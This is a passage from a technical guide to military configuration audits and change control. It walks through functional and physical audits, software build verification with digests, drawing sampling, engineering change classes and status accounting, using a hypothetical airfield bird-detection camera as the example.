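For false alarms, the contractor measures the sample in hours rather than birds. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one an hour, the probability of none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*), which is just under 5% for three hours. If there are no false alarms in three hours, the contractor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about one an hour. If the plan allows one false alarm, the test has to last about four and three-quarter hours for the same confidence. The test should include whatever might set off a false alarm, such as insects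 near the lens or the lights of a taxiing aircraft.

The matrix for the camera unit might then look like this. Every completed line refers to unit 0003 running version 2.3 of the detection program.

| Requirement | Method | Procedure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 95% of birds at 1 km | Test | Compare alarms with observers' log | 93 birds, 1 miss | Met, with 95% confidence |
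| At most one false alarm an hour | Test | Check every alarm against observers' log | 3 hours, no false alarms | Met, with 95% confidence |
| Work at temperatures down to −30°C | Test | Cool in a climate chamber | Lens fogged at −22°C | Not met |
| Withstand winds of 200 km/h | Analysis | Calculate stress on housing and mount | Highest stress is 70% of the limit | Met |
| Fit the existing mast | Inspection | Measure bolt holes | All within tolerance | Met |
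| Allow replacement within 30 minutes | Demonstration | Technician swaps the unit | 22 minutes | Met |
| Send alarms that the tower display can read | Test | Connect unit and display | None yet | Waiting for joint test |

### When a test is impossible or has to wait

The wind requirement relies on analysis because few contractors can produce a 200 km/h wind around a mast. The 1971 guide allows analysis or simulation where testing cannot completely verify a requirement, not simply where testing is expensive, and only if the results are sufficient to ensure the required performance. An auditor would want to see where the input figures came from and whether the calculation agrees with measurements at lower wind speeds.

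Data from another test can also sometimes substitute for a planned test. GAO reports that Boeing had about 6,550 test points left in its flight test program and identified about 440 that it could eliminate because data from other tests might be enough. At an FCA, the matrix would need to list the substitute data for each affected requirement, and the auditors would have to decide whether the data covered the same conditions.

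Nobody can fully test the alarm message until the camera unit and the tower display are working together. The team can finish the rest of the audit and record the FCA as partly complete, but it remains open until the joint test is over. *Handbook for Evaluation and Life Cycle Planning for Software* (Forshee, Fox-Daeke and colleagues, 1983) is an Air Force checklist written for MIL-STD-1521A. It instructs the government's representatives to identify such requirements at the FCA and schedule their verification during system testing. At a later formal qualification review, the representatives check that the postponed tests succeeded.

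### Extra steps for software

The contractor begins a software FCA with a briefing on the test results for each program. The contractor must describe every requirement the program failed to meet and propose a solution. It also accounts for the engineering changes it has made and tested, and those it has proposed.

The team then compares the test plans and procedures with the official data and checks that the final test report describes the tests accurately and completely. It confirms that the program includes every approved change and that someone has verified each one. The auditors also check the minutes of the preliminary and critical design reviews to see whether the contractor resolved the problems raised there. Under the 1971 guide, they review the draft product specification so that the contractor can correct it before the PCA.

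SMC's standard adds a review of the program's database, its use of storage, and the timing and order of its operations. Short functional tests can miss faults in these areas. For example, the detection program might find every bird in an hour of recorded pictures and still stop working after a week because it never deletes old ones. The team also checks the interface requirements and their tests.

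The team also reviews the user manuals. For the camera unit, these would include the instructions for adjusting the program's sensitivity. If the manual gave the wrong setting, a program that passed every test could perform badly at the air base.

Software audits can also save time by combining the FCA and PCA. *MIL-HDBK-61A* allows this because the contractor does not have to wait for a production line to make the first copy of the program.

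### Failing the specification or failing the user

The specification requires the unit to work at −30°C, so under *MIL-HDBK-61A* the fogged lens becomes an action item for the contractor to correct within the existing contract. The contractor finds the cause and corrects both the camera and its engineering data before repeating the qualification test.

Suppose controllers try the unit and find that pilots need a warning at 2 km because 1 km gives them too little time to react. The unit has met its specification, so the government would normally have to change the requirement and pay for the new design.

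Controllers and pilots usually discover such problems in operational testing, in which a separate military organization tries the product under realistic conditions. An FCA does not focus on those results, but they can still reveal a failure against the specification. Whether the contractor is responsible for a problem depends on the wording of the baseline, regardless of who found it. If operational testers found that the camera unit detected only 80% of starlings at dusk, the contractor would have to correct the shortfall, because the specification requires the unit to detect 95% of birds and makes no exception for starlings or dusk.

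GAO describes a test of whether the KC-46 tanker could survive an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. During the test, the program turned off or removed critical mission systems. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation concluded that the program had not fully tested the aircraft's ability to deliver fuel during or immediately after a pulse, and recommended retesting it in a realistic condition. Program officials replied that the test was adequate for the original contract specifications, but they were considering whether they needed more tests to meet stricter standards that the Department of Defense had issued after signing the contract.

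If the officials were right about the original specifications, Boeing had met its obligation on this point under the handbook's rule, and meeting the stricter standards would take a new requirement. The director's objection would still matter to an FCA team because it concerns the configuration of the aircraft under test. The team would have to check whether the specification allowed the program to turn those systems off.

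### Settling the findings and closing the audit

Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an auditor writes up each problem, identifying the item and the requirement, describing the discrepancy and recommending a remedy. The leader of the auditor's sub-team approves the write-up, rejects it or returns it for more work. An executive panel, which includes the two co-chairs and other senior people from both sides, then decides which approved write-ups to send to the contractor.

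The contractor typically has only hours to respond. It can agree and propose a correction, supply information that resolves the problem, dispute the finding, or argue that the contract does not require what the auditor wants. The panel then closes the item or assigns further work with a due date, and both co-chairs sign the write-up. For the fogged lens, the contractor might agree to fit a new seal and repeat the cold test within 60 days.

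The contractor prepares the official minutes, which contain the action items and their due dates as well as the usual record of who attended and what they discussed. The minutes also include certifications, which are signed statements about each area that the team reviewed. The main certification for an FCA covers the verification procedures and results. The sub-team states that it has reviewed them to make sure that:

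- the contractor followed the approved procedures;
- the reports are accurate and completely document the verification;
- the design meets the item and system specifications.

The sub-team then marks the procedures and results as accepted or unacceptable. Its members and chair sign the form and attach a list of the verifications they reviewed and any deficiencies. The covering page identifies the item by part number, serial number and contract, so later readers can tell which unit the form covers. For the camera unit, the sub-team would have to list the cold-weather failure as a deficiency and could not honestly certify that the design met every requirement.

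Another certification covers parts that the contractor ordered early because they take a long time to make. For example, if the contractor ordered 200 lenses before the tests ended, the team compares the drawings in that order with the design under audit. If they differ, the contractor has to change the order or explain the difference. Without this check, the factory could receive lenses for a camera whose design had since changed.

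An action item stays open until the responsible side supplies objective evidence that it has finished the work. For the new seal, the evidence would be a record of a successful test at −30°C; a letter stating that the contractor had installed the seal would not be enough. The co-chairs follow up on unfinished items, report progress to the program and contract offices, and issue a final summary when none remain. If the contractor has to deliver some units before it can correct a shortfall, it can request a variance for those units.

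The FCA must be complete before the government accepts an item developed at government expense. The contractor may alter the design after the FCA, for example to make a seal easier to install. The PCA team then has to confirm that the redesigned part meets the performance specification, in addition to comparing the finished unit with its drawings.

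## Carrying out a physical configuration audit

In a PCA, the auditors open a finished unit and compare it with its drawings, then check the factory's instructions, the acceptance tests and the list of unfinished work. MIL-STD-973 does not allow the audit to start until the FCA is complete or under way.

Suppose the camera contractor has fixed the fogged lens with a thicker seal and repeated the cold test. The team is now auditing unit 0008, one of the first production units, which runs version 2.4 of the detection program.

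### What the contractor supplies

The 1971 guide sets the same notice periods for a PCA as for an FCA, but the contractor's list of items for a PCA also includes serial, drawing and part numbers because the team will examine one particular unit.

Before the audit, the contractor has to work every approved change into a new revision of the affected document. Otherwise an auditor would have to read each drawing alongside a stack of change notices to find out what the current design is. At the audit, the contractor provides:

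- an index of drawings with the revision letter of each one;
- the manufacturing instructions for the parts that the government has chosen to check;
- lists of approved changes, unfinished changes and variances;
- a shortage list, which names any parts missing from the unit;
- acceptance test procedures and results;
- operating and maintenance manuals;
- the FCA minutes;
- a draft of the form on which the government will accept the unit.

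The contractor also brings its list of physical differences between the unit on the bench and the units it tested for the FCA, such as the camera's molded plastic housing. It must certify or demonstrate that none of these differences makes the item perform worse.

### Comparing the unit with its drawings

For each drawing, the auditor records the drawing number, revision letter, approval date and number of sheets, then compares the hardware with the drawing. The unit's part number, serial number and number of pieces must match. If the drawing shows six screws around the lens and the auditor counts five, that is a discrepancy even if the camera works.

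A drawing can be deficient even when the hardware matches it. The Electronic Systems Division told auditors to record a deficiency if a drawing still had a separate change notice attached or if the contractor had never formally released it to the factory.

The auditors also trace a major assembly's drawings from the top drawing down to those of individual parts. The camera's top drawing might list the processor board, and the board's drawing might list a bracket that has no drawing of its own. The current factory's workers can make the bracket because they know what it looks like, but another manufacturer could not.

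Finally, the auditors sample part numbers from the drawings, check that each is on the program's approved parts list, and look inside the unit to see whether the factory installed those parts.

### Manufacturing instructions and release records

Factory workers often build from instruction sheets that planners prepare from the drawings. As SMC points out, any disagreement between the sheets and the drawings will therefore appear in the hardware. SMC's auditors check that each sheet cites the latest released drawing and repeats the drawing's materials, dimensions, tolerances, finishes and special processes.

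Suppose the camera's engineers released revision C of the lens drawing to introduce the thicker seal, but the instruction sheet still cites revision B. A worker who follows the sheet will put the thinner seal in every camera. The cameras will pass a bench test at room temperature but fog up in their first cold winter. An auditor can find the problem by comparing the revision letter on the current drawing with the one cited on the instruction sheet.

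Poor work instructions can delay a program. Lockheed Martin builds hypersonic missiles for the Army and the Navy on a shared production line. According to DefenseScoop (2026), GAO found that "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards" had forced both services to delay several key milestones. GAO was assessing the production program, not reviewing a PCA, but a PCA team would look for the same faults in the instructions.

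The team also audits the contractor's engineering release system, the records and procedures through which a new drawing becomes official. The contractor must be able to use it to find out:

- which parts make up any assembly;
- which larger assembly uses a given part;
- which serial numbers have a given change;
- what the configuration was when the government accepted each item.

All releases go through one central authority, so an engineer acting alone can't send a new drawing to the factory. For the camera, the release records should show which units have the thin seal. The team also checks spare parts that the government ordered before the audit, since some may fit only the old design.

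### Acceptance tests and unfinished work

The team opens only one camera, so the government will rely on acceptance tests to judge the later ones. During the PCA, the team therefore has to check whether those tests are adequate. A half-hour bench test would not reveal a thin seal, so the team might ask the contractor to measure each seal before closing the housing.

The auditors can have the contractor repeat any acceptance test, and government representatives can watch. If the unit fails, the contractor repairs it and tests it again. For equipment that a subcontractor made, the contractor presents data from inspections and tests at the subcontractor's plant. A government representative must have witnessed those inspections and tests.

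Early production units often lack a few parts or approved changes. The government records its inspection and acceptance of a delivery on DD Form 250, and the auditors check that the draft form lists all the unfinished work. They also decide which corrections the contractor should make at the factory and which can wait until the unit is in the field.

Under the 1971 guide, if missing parts or tests prevent acceptance, the form lists a completion date for each. The government's contract office signs only the block for quality inspection at the plant. Acceptance must wait until the contractor makes the corrections or the government resolves the problem in another way. The Air Force had been more lenient with Agena 5001, accepting it before Lockheed made the corrections.

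### Certifications and the product baseline

The team signs a separate sheet for each area it has reviewed. The 1971 guide has eleven sheets, including one for maintenance history records and one for the document that assigns equipment to each site. MIL-STD-973 has nine, which the team might complete for unit 0008 as follows:

| Subject of the sheet | What the team certifies | Result for unit 0008 |
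|---|---|---|
| Product baseline | Which documents, of which issue and date, make up the baseline | Waiting for corrections |
| Specifications | They adequately define the item, its tests and its packaging | Accepted |
| Drawings | They are complete and match the unit | Discrepancy: drawing shows thick seal, unit has thin one |
| Acceptance tests | They are adequate and the contractor did them properly | Discrepancy: no check of the seal |
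| Shortages and unfinished changes | The list is complete and gives corrective action | Sunshade missing, due in 30 days |
| Variances | The team has reviewed all of them | Heater may take 12 minutes on the first ten units |
| Acceptance form | It describes the unit and lists unfinished work | Accepted after the contractor added the sunshade |
| Release and change control | The contractor's procedures are adequate | Deficiency: revision C never reached the instruction sheet |
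| Support plan and early orders | The plan is adequate and early orders match the current design | Accepted |

The certification package distinguishes between comments, which the contractor can leave uncorrected, and discrepancies, which the contractor must correct before the PCA can succeed. The government then approves, contingently approves or disapproves the audit. Contingent approval, which would suit unit 0008, means that the audit does not count as complete until the contractor finishes the action items. Disapproval means that the audit was seriously inadequate.

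The product baseline takes effect once the PCA succeeds and the government approves the product specification. Under the 1971 guide, the government's approval document directs the contracting officer to add the specification to the contract, where it governs acceptance of later units. From then on, the contractor can alter the design only through a formal engineering change.

The package also warns that establishing a baseline does not mean the contractor has delivered an operational system that meets the government's acceptance criteria.

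### Auditing software

The team compares several descriptions of the detection program. The source listing is the text the programmers wrote. The design description explains how the program's parts work and exchange data. The version description document identifies the release and typically lists its files, the changes since the previous version, the known problems and the installation instructions.

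The auditors check the top-level design against the detailed design, and the detailed design against the listing. Suppose the program ignores objects below a minimum size, which is four pixels in the design description but six in the listing. The contractor has to find out which minimum it intended and tested, then correct the other document. Otherwise a programmer who later relies on the description could miscalculate the distance at which the camera can detect a small bird.

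The team also checks that the code follows the agreed coding standards and that the manuals are complete. The Department of Defense advises against formally accepting the manuals until system testing has shown that their procedures are correct. If the program runs from a programmable chip, the documents must include instructions for installing it and confirming that the installation worked.

The auditor also checks whether the delivered version is the one listed in the version description document. NASA's *SWE-084*, a page of its software engineering handbook, gives the example of a pre-launch audit to confirm that the spacecraft has the correct flight software. An auditor can have camera unit 0008 display its version number, but that number is only text in the program. If a programmer changed the alarm threshold and forgot to change the number, the display would still show 2.4.

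Audit procedures differ in how firmly they connect the delivered program to the audited source. The Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate's *Physical Configuration Audit Checklist* (2018) covers the version description document, the listings and any open action items, but has no separate line for rebuilding the program. SMC has its auditors examine the disks or tapes the contractor will deliver. MIL-STD-973 goes further, requiring a demonstration that the program can be regenerated and then a comparison to confirm that the result is identical to the delivered copy.

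### Digests and repeatable builds

The processor board runs an executable file. A tool called a compiler translates the source code into this file (a process known as a build), usually with the help of other tools and ready-made libraries. An auditor could read all the source code and still not know whether the delivered file was built from it.

The team builds the program from the audited source code, following the written build procedure, and compares the result with the delivered file. MIL-STD-973 requires the team to use only tools that the contractor is delivering or that the government already owns. If the program could be built only with the contractor's private tools, the government would depend on that contractor for every future correction.

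A cryptographic digest, a short value that a standard function computes from a file, makes the comparison easy to record and repeat. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 letters and digits for a file of any size. Changing a single bit gives a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If the rebuilt and delivered files have the same digest, they are almost certainly identical.

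The auditors could compare the two files directly, but recording a digest in the version description document also lets a technician at the air base check the program in unit 0008 years later without another copy. The technician needs to get the recorded digest from a protected source, because someone who could replace both the program and the digest would escape detection.

This method works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings produce an identical file every time. Many builds are not repeatable by default. The tools may insert the current time or the name of a folder, or combine files in a different order on another computer. Two untampered builds of the same source code then have different digests, and an auditor can't tell from the digests whether the difference is a harmless date or an altered alarm threshold.

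The contractor can usually prevent this by specifying the exact version of each tool and library, using a fixed date and always combining the files in the same order. If the files still differ, the auditors have to find and explain each difference, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

A matching digest does not show that the program is correct, because both files will contain any mistakes in the source code and any that the compiler introduces. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in the wrong units. Rebuilding that software could have produced a perfect match despite the error. NASA's guidance on configuration audits cites one of the recommendations made after the accident, which was to check all data passing between the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the contractor against the specification.

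### How many drawings to check

A large product can have too many drawings for the team to compare every one with the hardware. The 1971 guide allows auditors to use the military's standard sampling tables, and MIL-STD-973 allows any valid sampling method unless the government's co-chair directs otherwise.

Suppose a radar has 400 drawings, of which 20 contain an error, and the auditors choose 55 at random. The chance that the first drawing is correct is 380/400. If it is, the chance that the next is also correct is 379/399, and so on. The chance that the sample contains only correct drawings is the product of 55 such fractions:

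380/400 × 379/399 × … × 326/346 ≈ 0.048

The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 faulty drawings. With 54 drawings, the chance would be just under 95%. If fewer drawings contain errors, the team needs a much larger sample:

| Drawings with an error, out of 400 | Chance that a sample of 55 includes none of them | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
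|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 28 |
| 20 | 5% | 55 |
| 5 | 48% | 180 |
| 1 | 86% | 380 |

If the auditors find no errors in a sample of 55 drawings, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 are wrong, but they can't conclude that all 400 are right. If five were wrong, a sample of this size would miss all five almost half the time, and one of those five could show a safety-critical part.

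The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error in the drawings they check. If they notice only 80% of errors, and each faulty drawing contains one error, their chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 91%.

Auditors often have good reason to choose certain drawings deliberately, such as those that changed after the FCA. This may uncover more errors, but the percentages above apply only to a random sample. A sensible plan is to check every safety-critical or recently changed drawing and a random sample of the rest. If the team finds an error, it should look for the cause. For example, if a drafter overlooked a change notice, the team should check every drawing the notice affected.

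### Choosing the unit, the date and the auditors

Under MIL-STD-973, the government and the contractor choose the unit together. If the contractor chose alone, it could prepare one unit with special care. The first unit off the line may include hand-fitted parts that later units won't have. But if the team waits for a more typical unit, the factory may repeat a mistake in the meantime. Opening a sealed product such as the camera can disturb it, so the contractor may need to reseal it and repeat the acceptance test.

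The best time for a PCA depends on who will build the product. Development hardware is often a preproduction prototype, so if the developer will also be the manufacturer, programs usually postpone the PCA until the first production contract. If companies will compete for production, the government needs one PCA during development to give bidders a verified baseline and another during the first production contract to bring the documents into line with the final design. The PCA for software usually takes place during development, although programs often delay it until they have tested the software with the hardware.

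Hardware programs often hold the FCA and PCA separately. The Army did so for the Paladin, a self-propelled howitzer, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Functional and Physical Configuration Audits of the Army Paladin Program* (1996). The program office held FCAs on five occasions between June 1990 and September 1995, and carried out the PCA on the first system produced from October to December 1992. The office and the contractor examined all components and assemblies that had quality assurance provisions and specifications, and resolved the deficiencies during the audit. In April 1993, the office awarded the production contract that was current at the time of the report.

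The Inspector General judged the PCA adequate but found gaps in the FCAs. In February 1996, 10 of about 900 line items from the system specification had not achieved the required performance, and the program's database listed no responsible officer or completion date for any of them. Another 88 had apparently never been through an FCA. The program office found that 57 of these either could not be tested or had already met the requirement, and resolved the rest by the end of April. By early May, the Army had accepted 338 of the 877 howitzers it planned to buy, although some performance requirements were still unmet.

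Software programs can combine the two audits, and NASA suggests doing so for small projects.

Letting the contractor conduct the PCA, as is usual under a performance specification, saves the government work but may leave it with less evidence in a lawsuit. According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, one test courts use to decide whether the government and its contractor are liable is whether the government took part in the design and exercised discretion over it. Configuration audits help document the government's participation and discretion.

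### When to repeat the audit

A product baseline can remain accurate while the factory's ability to build from it declines. *MIL-HDBK-61A* recommends considering another PCA if production stops for several years and then restarts. By then, suppliers may have closed and experienced workers may have left, taking their unrecorded methods with them.

The handbook gives the same advice when a new contractor or supplier takes over a complex or hard-to-build item, whether or not the government controls the design. The 1971 guide is stricter and requires a PCA on the first item from any new contractor, even if the previous contractor's item passed. When the government rebuys an item already in the inventory, it decides how much of the audit to repeat.

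### How records drift from equipment in service

After delivery, technicians repair and modify each unit and are supposed to update its record each time. The handbook attributes inaccurate records to expediency, unauthorized changes, cannibalization, overwork, unfinished paperwork and carelessness.

Cannibalization means taking a part from one unit to repair another. Suppose camera unit 0008 fails an hour before the morning flights, and a technician replaces its processor board with the one from unit 0012. If the technician doesn't record the change, the records for both units will be wrong. The base may later order a part that doesn't fit unit 0008, or send unit 0012 to a repair shop that expects a board inside.

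Even if technicians miss few entries, a unit's record is likely to become incomplete as repairs accumulate. If they fail to record 2% of repairs and nobody corrects the omissions, a unit with 50 repairs has only about a 36% chance of having a complete record (0.98^50).

Sometimes a technician can't safely repair or modify a unit until someone has established what is in it. The handbook's remedy is to inspect the unit against its approved documents, as in a PCA. For each difference, the technicians can either restore the unit to its documented configuration or correct the record to show what is installed. Correcting the record may be enough if the swapped board is an approved version. If someone has fitted an unapproved lens, correcting the record would still leave the base with a camera that nobody had shown could detect birds at 1 km.

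## Controlling changes and keeping records after the audits

People will want to change the camera unit after the audits. A lens supplier may close, a programmer may find a mistake, or controllers may ask for better warnings. Change control lets the government judge a change before it reaches an air base, and status accounting records which units have that change.

Suppose the government has bought 40 camera units for four air bases and controls both the drawings and the source code. The detection program scores each object in a picture from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a bird, and sends an alarm if the score is above 0.60. The units detect 95% of birds, as the specification requires, but the bases report that most of the birds they miss are starlings. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 should catch more starlings but will probably also cause more false alarms.

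### Writing the proposal

Under the Department of Defense's MIL-HDBK-61A, the government confirms that it needs a change and sets limits on cost and schedule before asking the contractor for an engineering change proposal (ECP). The handbook discourages contractors from submitting major ECPs unasked, except for safety problems, defects and large savings. The contractor can start with a preliminary ECP. For software, this lets the government approve the idea before anyone writes the code.

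The full proposal for the new threshold might contain the following:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Lower the alarm threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 and release the program as version 2.5 |
| Need | Bases report missed starlings, which will continue if the government rejects the change |
| Alternatives | A sharper camera, at much higher cost |
| Documents affected | Source code, design description, version description, user manual |
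| Performance | More birds detected, more false alarms |
| Interfaces | Same alarm message, but more messages an hour to the tower display |
| Safety | Fewer missed birds, but controllers may ignore alarms if too many are false |
| Spares | Technicians must also load version 2.5 on spare units |
| Verification | Replay recorded pictures and measure the false alarm rate |
| Units affected | All 40 delivered units and all later ones |
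| Installation | 20 minutes per unit, with the unit out of service |
| Cost | $30,000, including tests and visits to the bases |

The handbook advises the contractor to word the description so that it can be copied into the contract as the authorization. "Lower the alarm threshold from 0.60 to 0.55" would be specific enough, but "Improve the detection of small birds" would let the contractor change almost anything in the program.

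### Class I and Class II changes

The contractor also classifies the change, and the government settles any disagreement. Under MIL-STD-973, a change is Class I if it would do any of the following:

- take performance, weight, an interface or another requirement in the functional or allocated baseline outside its specified limits;
- alter the product baseline in a way that affects, for example, safety, compatibility with other equipment or the interchangeability of parts, or that requires someone to modify delivered units;
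- affect the government's costs, a warranty or a delivery date.

Every other engineering change is Class II. The new threshold is Class I because the bases must reload 40 delivered units and the government must pay for the work. It also meets the standard's criterion for preset adjustments that affect performance enough to require a new identification number.

MIL-HDBK-61A has similar criteria but applies them only to documents that the government controls or cites in the contract. A contractor that controlled the source code could change the threshold without an ECP, as long as the program still met its specification and the change did not affect anything the government supports, such as manuals or test equipment.

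| Class | EIA-649 term | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Major | The government's configuration control board, after which the contracting officer authorizes the work |
| Class II | Minor | Usually the contractor, once a government representative agrees that the change is Class II; the government itself if the contract says so |

The newer terms need care because organizations define "minor" differently. EIA-649-1 equates Major with Class I but leaves the definition of Major to the instructions for the ECP form. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) supplies the missing definition as contract wording. It classifies any change that affects an approved baseline as Major and, like the standard, limits Minor to administrative or documentation corrections. The Department of Defense's 2012 draft of MIL-STD-3046 puts such corrections in a separate "administrative"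 class and uses Minor for small physical changes. Moving a screw hole inside the camera's housing by a millimeter could therefore be Minor under the draft and Major under the center's wording.

### A new supplier for the same lens

Suppose the company that makes the camera's lens is closing, and another company offers a lens with identical specifications. The classification depends on how the camera's documents describe the lens:

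- If the drawing gives only dimensions and optical properties, no approved document has to change, so the contractor doesn't need an ECP.
- If the parts list gives the old maker's part number, the contractor has to revise the list. This is normally a Class II change if the lenses are interchangeable and the government's costs stay the same.
- If the lens has a source control drawing, which names the only approved suppliers of a part, adding a supplier is Class I under MIL-HDBK-61A. MIL-STD-973 applies this rule only to configuration items and repairable items, so a lens that nobody repairs might be exempt.

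### Deciding how much to retest

The Department of Defense's *Configuration Verification and Audit*, a chapter of MIL-HDBK-61A, states that "a complete retest and FCA are not required for each ECP". The contractor must carry out only the verification specified in the engineering change proposal (ECP). This can range from a simple analysis of how closely the new design resembles the old one to a test program like the original qualification. If the change adds a new configuration item, that item gets its own FCA, and the contractor normally retests some of the existing system with the new item installed.

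Without this rule, the contractor might have to spend weeks counting birds and return the camera to the climate chamber whenever a programmer changed a number. But the contractor will probably never run a test that the proposal leaves out, so the rule depends on engineers being able to tell which functions a change may affect.

They can do this for the threshold by finding every place the code uses it. An object that scored above 0.60 will also score above 0.55, so version 2.5 should detect every bird that version 2.4 detected in the same pictures. The contractor can confirm this by replaying recorded pictures through both versions. The change does not affect the housing or the lens, so the wind analysis and cold test results still apply.

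The contractor does have to repeat the false alarm test. The original plan required three hours without a false alarm. If version 2.5 has a true rate of 0.3 false alarms an hour, it is well within the limit of one an hour but has only a 41% chance of passing that test. A plan that allows five false alarms in about ten and a half hours would give the government the same 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, and version 2.5 would have a 90% chance of passing.

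The search through the code may also reveal a less obvious effect. For example, if the program saves a picture of every object that scores above the threshold, version 2.5 will save more pictures and may fill the unit's storage sooner. The proposal should then include a storage test, which an engineer who missed that line of code would leave out.

To check the new lens, the contractor could measure it, photograph the same test targets through the old and new lenses, and repeat the cold test, since a slightly different rim might let the seal leak. If the pictures match, the contractor has little reason to count birds again. But two lenses with the same dimensions and sharpness may have different coatings, and a poor coating can cause glare when the sun is low. If the specification has no limit on glare and nobody tests for it, the new lens will pass even with a poor coating.

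The assumption is harder to defend for a trained neural network, because retraining can change its behavior in ways that engineers cannot trace through the code.

### The configuration control board

A Class I proposal goes to the government's configuration control board. Under MIL-HDBK-61A, the program manager normally chairs the board, and its members represent engineering, logistics, training, production, contracting and configuration management. Members record whether they agree, but the chair decides. For the new threshold, the training representative might ask for a briefing to prepare controllers for the extra alarms.

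MIL-STD-973 sets a target of 48 hours for the technical decision on an emergency change proposal, 30 days for an urgent one and 90 days for a routine one. An emergency could be a hazard that might kill someone or a software failure that stops the system from doing its job.

The board cannot approve a change to a document that another organization controls. For example, if the new threshold required a different alarm message and the tower display's contractor controlled the interface document, the board might have to wait for that contractor to approve the change.

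The board also decides which units will get the change and when. For hardware, it weighs the urgency of the problem against the stock of old parts and the time the factory needs to obtain new ones. Substituting a part on the production line may cost little or nothing extra, but in a retrofit the government pays for the old part, the new part, and the labor of taking the unit apart.

After the board approves a proposal, it issues a directive, but the contractor can't start work until the contracting officer authorizes the change, usually by modifying the contract. MIL-STD-973 makes an exception for a unit that doesn't work during installation or checkout. Unless the contract forbids it, the contractor can correct that unit immediately, but must notify the government within 48 hours of finding that the unit needs the change and submit an ECP within a further 30 days.

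### Installing and confirming the change

For version 2.5, the contractor revises the code, the design description, the version description and the manual, and sends the bases the new program with its cryptographic digest. At each base, a technician loads the program, checks the version number and digest, and reports the unit's serial number and the installation date.

For units still in production, the Department of Defense considers it normally enough to check that the manufacturing instructions include the change and to inspect the first units that have it. When technicians retrofit many units over several months, the program needs a plan for how thoroughly to verify each unit and which records to keep.

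The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process for Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024) is mandatory throughout the center, which manages Air Force weapon systems. Under it, a change is complete only when the program office has official evidence that the change was implemented and has updated the documents. The overall sequence dates back to at least 1988, when the Department of Defense's *Configuration Control* listed ten steps, from determining the need for a change to verifying it and distributing the revised documents.

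### Variances

A variance allows particular units to depart from the approved documents, while an engineering change alters the documents. The variance that allows 12 minutes for clearing frost covers only the first ten camera units, so unit 0011 has to meet the specification's ten-minute limit. If the government decided to accept 12 minutes for every unit, it would need an ECP to revise the specification.

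MIL-STD-973 used "deviation" for permission that a contractor requested before manufacture and "waiver" for permission it requested during or after manufacture. MIL-HDBK-61A combined the two under "deviation" because people often confused them, and newer texts use "variance". The handbook has three grades:

| Grade | What the departure affects | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | None of the factors below | Usually the government's contract administration office or a local review board |
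| Major | Performance, reliability, interchangeability, health or similar factors | Configuration control board, followed by the contracting officer |
| Critical | Safety | As for a major variance, but only in extreme circumstances and with the commanding officer's approval |

The slow heater is a major variance because it affects performance. The contracting officer should negotiate something in return, such as a lower price, because the government is not getting what it ordered.

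If a contractor needs the same variance more than twice, MIL-STD-973 calls for both sides to consider an engineering change instead. The repetition may mean that the requirement is too strict or that the factory has not corrected the cause of the problem. The standard does not allow variances for code listings, so the contractor has to propose an engineering change to deliver a copy of the detection program with an unapproved line of code.

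### Status accounting

Status accounting combines the approvals, variances and installation reports into a record of what each unit should contain and what it does contain. Suppose the government has approved the new lens as an alternative to the original, along with version 2.5. The records for the 40 units might then show:

| Units | Air base | Approved configuration | Installed configuration | Pending changes |
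|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001–0010 | A | Either lens, version 2.5 | Original lens, version 2.5, slow heater under variance | Faster heater, due in June |
| 0011–0020 | B | Either lens, version 2.5 | Original lens, version 2.4 | Version 2.5, due in April |
| 0021–0030 | C | Either lens, version 2.5 | Original lens, version 2.5 | None |
| 0031–0040 | D | Either lens, version 2.5 | New lens, version 2.5 | None |

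The Department of Defense's 2012 draft calls the approved configuration "as-designed" and the installed configuration "as-maintained". A full record also includes the "as-built" configuration, what the factory made, with any variances.

One evening, unit 0034 fails to raise an alarm for a flock flying out of a low sun, and a technician suspects glare from the new lens. The records help to answer several questions:

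- **Which units have the new lens?** Units 0031 to 0040, all at base D.
- **Could version 2.5 be the cause?** The units at bases A and C run the same version with the original lens. If they detect birds against a low sun, the lens is the more likely cause.
- **What was in unit 0034 that evening?** The records should show its configuration on any past date, even if someone has since replaced the lens or reloaded the program.
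- **What can the base install instead?** The original lens is still approved, so the base can refit it without a new ECP.
- **Why did the tests miss the problem?** The lens's change record leads to its test results, which show that nobody tested for glare.

For code, the record should include the version number, the digest, and the sensitivity setting that technicians chose at the base. Two units with identical programs may respond differently to the same bird because their settings differ, and if the settings aren't recorded, nobody will be able to tell why from the records.

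Software can also report its own identity. MIL-HDBK-61A noted in 2001 that it was becoming common to read embedded identifiers over a product's data connections. A computer at each base could collect the version, digest and setting from every camera unit overnight and flag any that did not match the records. The computer could not detect a different lens unless the lens had an electronic identifier.

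### How change control breaks down

A contractor on a tight schedule has a reason to call a change Class II. A routine Class I decision can take three months and usually requires a contract modification, while a Class II change can normally go ahead once a government representative agrees with the classification. By 2001, the government had in many cases delegated even that check to contractors.

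A contractor can also misclassify a change by honest mistake. MIL-HDBK-61A gives the example of a redesigned circuit card whose documents the contractor controls. The redesign alone is not a Class I change, but it becomes one if the government has to alter its automatic test equipment to suit the new card. A contractor that checks only whether the card fits and works could miss this. The government's repair shop might then reject good cards because its equipment is still set up to test the old design.

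Slow decisions also mean that more units are built to the old design. If the factory builds four cameras a month and the board takes six months instead of three to approve a better seal, 12 more cameras will leave the factory with the old one. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center aims for a decision within 90 days and rates a change red if it takes more than 120. It counts from the day the government receives the formal proposal to the day the chair signs the decision. This excludes the time the contractor takes to prepare the proposal and the time needed to modify the contract and install the change, so a program can meet the target before any unit has the change.

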